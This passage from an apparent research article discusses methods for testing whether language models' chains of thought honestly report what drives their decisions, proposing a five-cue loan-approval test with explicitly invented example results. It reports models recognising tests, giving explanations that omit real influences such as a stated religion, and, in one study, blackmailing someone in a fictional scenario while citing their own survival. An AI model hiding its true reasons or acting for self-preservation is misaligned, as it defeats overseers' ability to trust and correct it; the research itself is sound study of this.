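| Observer control | The observer lacks only what the judge alone could know | Roughly, as background knowledge differs | Yes, if both get the same text and training examples | Carries over |
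| Planted policies | The judge follows the policy, and explains it much as it would a natural one | Rarely, so researchers use formulas or simulations | Researchers can check that the model follows the policy, but its explanations may be unusual | Carries over as a check on the method |
| Process tracing | The record shows the process without changing it | Mostly, if people only say what they are thinking | No, as the model uses the text it writes | Carries over with changes |

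### The reasons for the verdicts

The method of repeating cases improves most when the subject is a model instead of an expert. A model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer, so 20 answers to the same case give a fair estimate of how likely it is to decide each way. This works only if the model samples its words partly at random, since otherwise the 20 answers would be nearly identical.

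Fitting a regression to a model's decisions is easy, but writing suitable cases is harder. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. When four applications differed only in names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. These ties may not reflect fairness, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the models never tied them all and mentioned such a test only 2% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran can't tell whether the models tied applications because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise identical.

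It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that it can, but also a study in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

Models also respond to features of a text that aren't on the researchers' list of cues. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference could be due to chance. When Laubrock asked models to spot deceptive reviews, models with assistant training judged long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although length and detail were almost unrelated to truthfulness. Researchers can deal with some of these effects by varying the layout. *PriceBench*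 (2026), a test of models that book hotels, presents every choice twice with the options swapped, so that a preference for the first option doesn't distort the weights for price or quality.

Models readily supply ratings, but these may be no more accurate than a one-word reason. Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each of the four attributes was. The highest-scoring attribute drove the choice 61.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the model just named one. The scores were more consistent. Across two versions of the same problem, they pointed to the same attribute 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for named attributes. A model can evidently be consistent about its reasons without being right. To test a chain of thought, researchers should score the reasons it contains instead of asking for ratings later.

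Policy recognition is the only method to drop. The Plymouth GPs could look at charts and try to recall how they had treated patients ten months earlier. If researchers paste a model's earlier decisions into the prompt, it can work out the right chart as any observer could. Without those decisions, it might draw on a policy learned in training or pick the chart that looks most sensible. None of these would show whether its chains of thought had given the right reasons.

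The observer control is easier to run fairly on models, because researchers can give the observer the same evidence as the model it observes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence of special self-knowledge.

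Planted policies are valuable because they give researchers cases in which they know whether an answer came from the computation that a chain of thought describes. As *SIFT* (2026) points out, nobody can observe this directly. But success with planted behaviour may not carry over to natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's activations. All three had helped uncover behaviours that researchers had trained into models, but none helped an observer predict natural behaviours better than the transcript alone did. A planted policy can therefore show that a test is broken, but a test that passes may still miss influences that a model picked up in ordinary training.

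Process tracing needs the biggest changes. A chain of thought can be part of the model's computation, so researchers have to alter the text and rerun the model to find out what each part does.

### From average weights to single answers

A captured weight describes a policy across many cases, so it doesn't establish why a bank refused one particular applicant. To find out, researchers have to repeatedly change her file and request a new decision.

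Matton and colleagues did this with a medical exam question about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. They removed one fact at a time and collected 50 answers to each version. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the treatment Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose (0.32, on a scale where zero means no change), yet none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10. These estimates also draw on the model's answers to other questions, so they don't reflect this case alone.

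Karvonen and colleagues studied one prompt at a time, using repeated answers to it. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when they moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

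Even this kind of test can't show what caused the result of a single run. If a model refuses an applicant in 55 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 when a sentence about her religion is removed, religion made the difference in at least about 35 of the 55 refusals. But as with the shoppers choosing stockings, nobody can tell which ones. So if the chain of thought for one of the 55 refusals doesn't mention religion, it has probably left out a reason for the refusal.

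### A five-cue loan test

The following design is a proposal assembled from this evidence. None of the groups whose methods it borrows has run it as a whole.

A model acts as a loan officer, reasons in writing, and approves or refuses each application. Five cues vary, each between two levels: debts (low or high), repayment record (clean or with missed payments), religious affiliation (stated or not), time at the current address (ten years or one) and purpose of the loan (home repairs or a car). Income and everything else stay the same. Combining the levels in every possible way gives 2⁵ = 32 applications. The model judges each one 20 times, always in a new conversation, which produces 640 decisions and 640 chains of thought.

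The 20 samples should use 20 versions of each application, made by combining five orders of the facts with four wordings, so that the effects of order or wording aren't mistaken for the effect of a cue. The model sees one application at a time, along with a few ordinary details, and never sees two that differ only in a single suspicious line. Afterwards, the researchers can show the model some of the requests it received and ask what they were for. The question should be open-ended, because when Vohra and Ravikiran offered multiple-choice answers, models identified 74% of the rankings that involved no demographic comparison as fairness tests.

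Each cue is at one level in 320 decisions and at the other level in another 320, and its effect is the difference in approval rates. The 95% margin of error is at most about 8 percentage points. A cue counts as used if the 95% interval around its effect excludes zero. It counts as unused if the interval includes zero and stays within 15 points of it, and as unresolved otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues also allow at most 15 points for a change with no real effect. Under this rule, at least nine in ten cues with no effect would count as unused.

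Another model reads the chains of thought and records which cues each one cites as reasons, leaving out facts that are merely listed. A cue counts as claimed if more than half of the chains cite it as a reason. Since Young found that the scoring method can reverse the ranking of models, the researchers should report results for a strict and a lenient standard and have people check a sample. The model that scored chains of thought for Arcuschin and colleagues agreed with human judgments 84% of the time on such a sample.

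The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Cue | Effect on approval | Chains citing it | Used | Claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | −45 points | 96% | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Missed payments | −30 points | 88% | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Religious affiliation stated | −12 points | 2% | Yes | No | Omission |
| One year at address | −2 points | 61% | No | Yes | False claim |
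| Loan for a car | 1 point | 7% | No | No | Correct |

Three cues affected the model's decisions, and it left out one of them, so the omission rate is 1 in 3. The model also claimed to use one of the two cues that had no effect, so the false claim rate is 1 in 2. These rates come from only five cues in one task, so they don't describe the model in general. A study would need many such tasks to compare models or decide which error is more common.

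Chen and colleagues list three possible reasons for a mismatch between stated and captured weights: a lack of insight, inconsistent judgment, and a difference between the cues researchers measure and the ones judges have in mind. In this design, the repeated samples show how inconsistent the model is, and labelled facts make it less likely that the model's explanations and the researchers' measurements refer to different cues. Any mismatch that remains would be better evidence that the explanations are wrong.

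The same 640 decisions also include single-case tests, because each application has five neighbours that differ from it by one cue. Suppose the model approves an applicant with low debts and missed payments 16 times out of 20 when her file doesn't state a religion, and 9 times out of 20 when it does. It might approve an applicant with low debts and a clean record all 20 times, whether or not the file states a religion. Explanations that don't mention religion would then leave out a reason for many of the first applicant's refusals, but not for the second applicant's approvals. Twenty samples are too few to be sure, since the margin of error on such a difference can be as large as 31 percentage points. The researchers should rerun the cases that matter with the original wording, using a hundred samples of each version to reduce the margin to 14 points or less.

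### Adding an observer, a planted policy and an edit

An observer model receives each application and the decision, but not the chain of thought, and names the likely reasons. If it also names debts, missed payments and time at the address, we have learned nothing from the chains that an outsider wouldn't guess. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model's explanation of a human choice deserves credit only if it does better than a system that predicts the choice and then adds a plausible story.

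The observer's false claims of influence matter too. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts in which a user had offered an opinion on a moral dispute and another model had then given its verdict. Opus said every time that the user's opinion had influenced the verdict, although it had made no difference in half the cases. Opus therefore did no better than chance, even though it never missed a real influence.

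A second observer reads the chain of thought as well and predicts the decision on a neighbouring application. Hase and Potts (2026) use such an observer in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* and warn it not to assume that the model will answer correctly. Some of the neighbouring applications must differ in religion, because otherwise leaving religion out of the chain of thought would not affect the observer's score.

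To check the method, the researchers repeat the whole test on copies of the model with planted policies. One copy is trained to penalise a stated religion and write that it does so, and another to penalise it and hide the fact. The test should find an omission only in the second. In a similar check by Arcuschin and colleagues, the test missed six of 40 hidden biases because the scoring model counted related terms in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. The planted effects should also vary in size. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 ranking positions and recovered 0.48. With a planted disparity of 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero.

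The last step is to edit the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a refusal contains the sentence "She has lived at her address for only a year, which suggests instability." It is better to have the model rewrite this sentence until its meaning changes than to have researchers write a replacement, because a model may ignore text that doesn't sound like its own reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences written by people or copied from other chains had small effects on decisions, while replacements the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. After the rewrite, the researchers let the model continue and discard any run in which the old reason comes back.

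Macar and colleagues used this method on models that blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario. Some of their chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the blackmail. The models dropped this reason after about one to four rewrites, and removing it hardly changed what they did.

In the loan test, if removing the sentence about the address from the chain of thought doesn't change the refusal rate, the sentence played no part in the decision. If refusals become less common, the sentence helped to produce them, even though time at the address had no effect in the files. This could happen if a stated religion made the model more likely to refuse and the model then generated an objection to support refusal. If the applicant had lived at the address for ten years, the model would have generated a different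 objection. The false claim about the address would then have contributed to the refusal without revealing that religion had prompted it.

The researchers should also check that the rest of the text fits the new decision. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if inserted reasoning changes the model's later reasoning or answer, and if the reasoning, explanation and answer agree before and after the insertion. The researchers can also ask the model to explain its decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert a reason into a model's reasoning, such as a worry about how pseudoscience uses Einstein's name. They then ask why the model left Einstein out of its answer, and record whether it discloses that reason, makes up another or evades the question.

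Editing one sentence will miss an influence that is spread over the whole chain. Macar and colleagues took chains influenced by a misleading hint and moved their opening parts into a prompt without the hint. The longer the part they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. If religion influenced the loan decisions in this way, removing any single sentence might have little effect.

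### What this test cannot detect

With 640 decisions, the five-cue test can easily miss small effects. If religion's effect were only the 3.7 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4, the test would usually count religion as unused, though a regulator might care a great deal about an effect that small. Detecting it four times out of five could take about 5,700 decisions, which should come from many base applications so that the result doesn't depend on one invented applicant.

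The test also can't find an influence that nobody thought to vary. Because income is the same in every case, the design can't show whether it mattered or whether a chain that cites it is accurate. A study of how models choose television shows might vary each show's fame, genre and age but always list the shows in the same order. It would miss the effect of that order, which is the main reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*. An automated search can suggest cues to add. Karvonen and colleagues' program looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each example, at a cost of one or two dollars. It can still miss causes that the model running the search doesn't test.

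The test can also miss interactions between cues. All 32 combinations of the varied cues are present, so the researchers can test whether religion matters more for applicants with missed payments, but only if they add interaction terms to the regression. They can't detect interactions with a cue they kept constant.

A coding error by Gemma 3 27B shows how misleading this can be. The model misread what the short function randomNum(max, min) returns, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min" rather than the arithmetic. It made the mistake about 87% of the time with both names present, about 17% with "min" alone, about 7% with "max" alone, and 3% with neutral names. Researchers who tested "max" only with a neutral name in place of "min" would have found that it raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points.

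Some tasks don't reduce to cues. In a long proof, each step depends on earlier ones, so changing an assumption may produce a different problem instead of a different decision about the same one. There is also no approval rate to compare. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that for open-ended tasks, researchers could replace the yes-or-no decision with another measure, such as a quality score or how often something comes up. That can work when one feature of the prompt affects one feature of the output. For example, Karvonen and colleagues describe a user who asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and 27 of the 30 chains of thought didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeker.

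A proof has no equally obvious feature to count. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to name all the important causes and correctly describe how they relate. A list of causes may be most of what a loan applicant needs, but most of the reasoning in a proof is in how the steps relate, which scoring cues as used or claimed leaves out. Researchers can remove a lemma and let the model continue, which may show whether the model needed it. But if the model finds another way to finish the proof, they learn that the lemma was replaceable and still don't know whether the original text described how the model found the proof.
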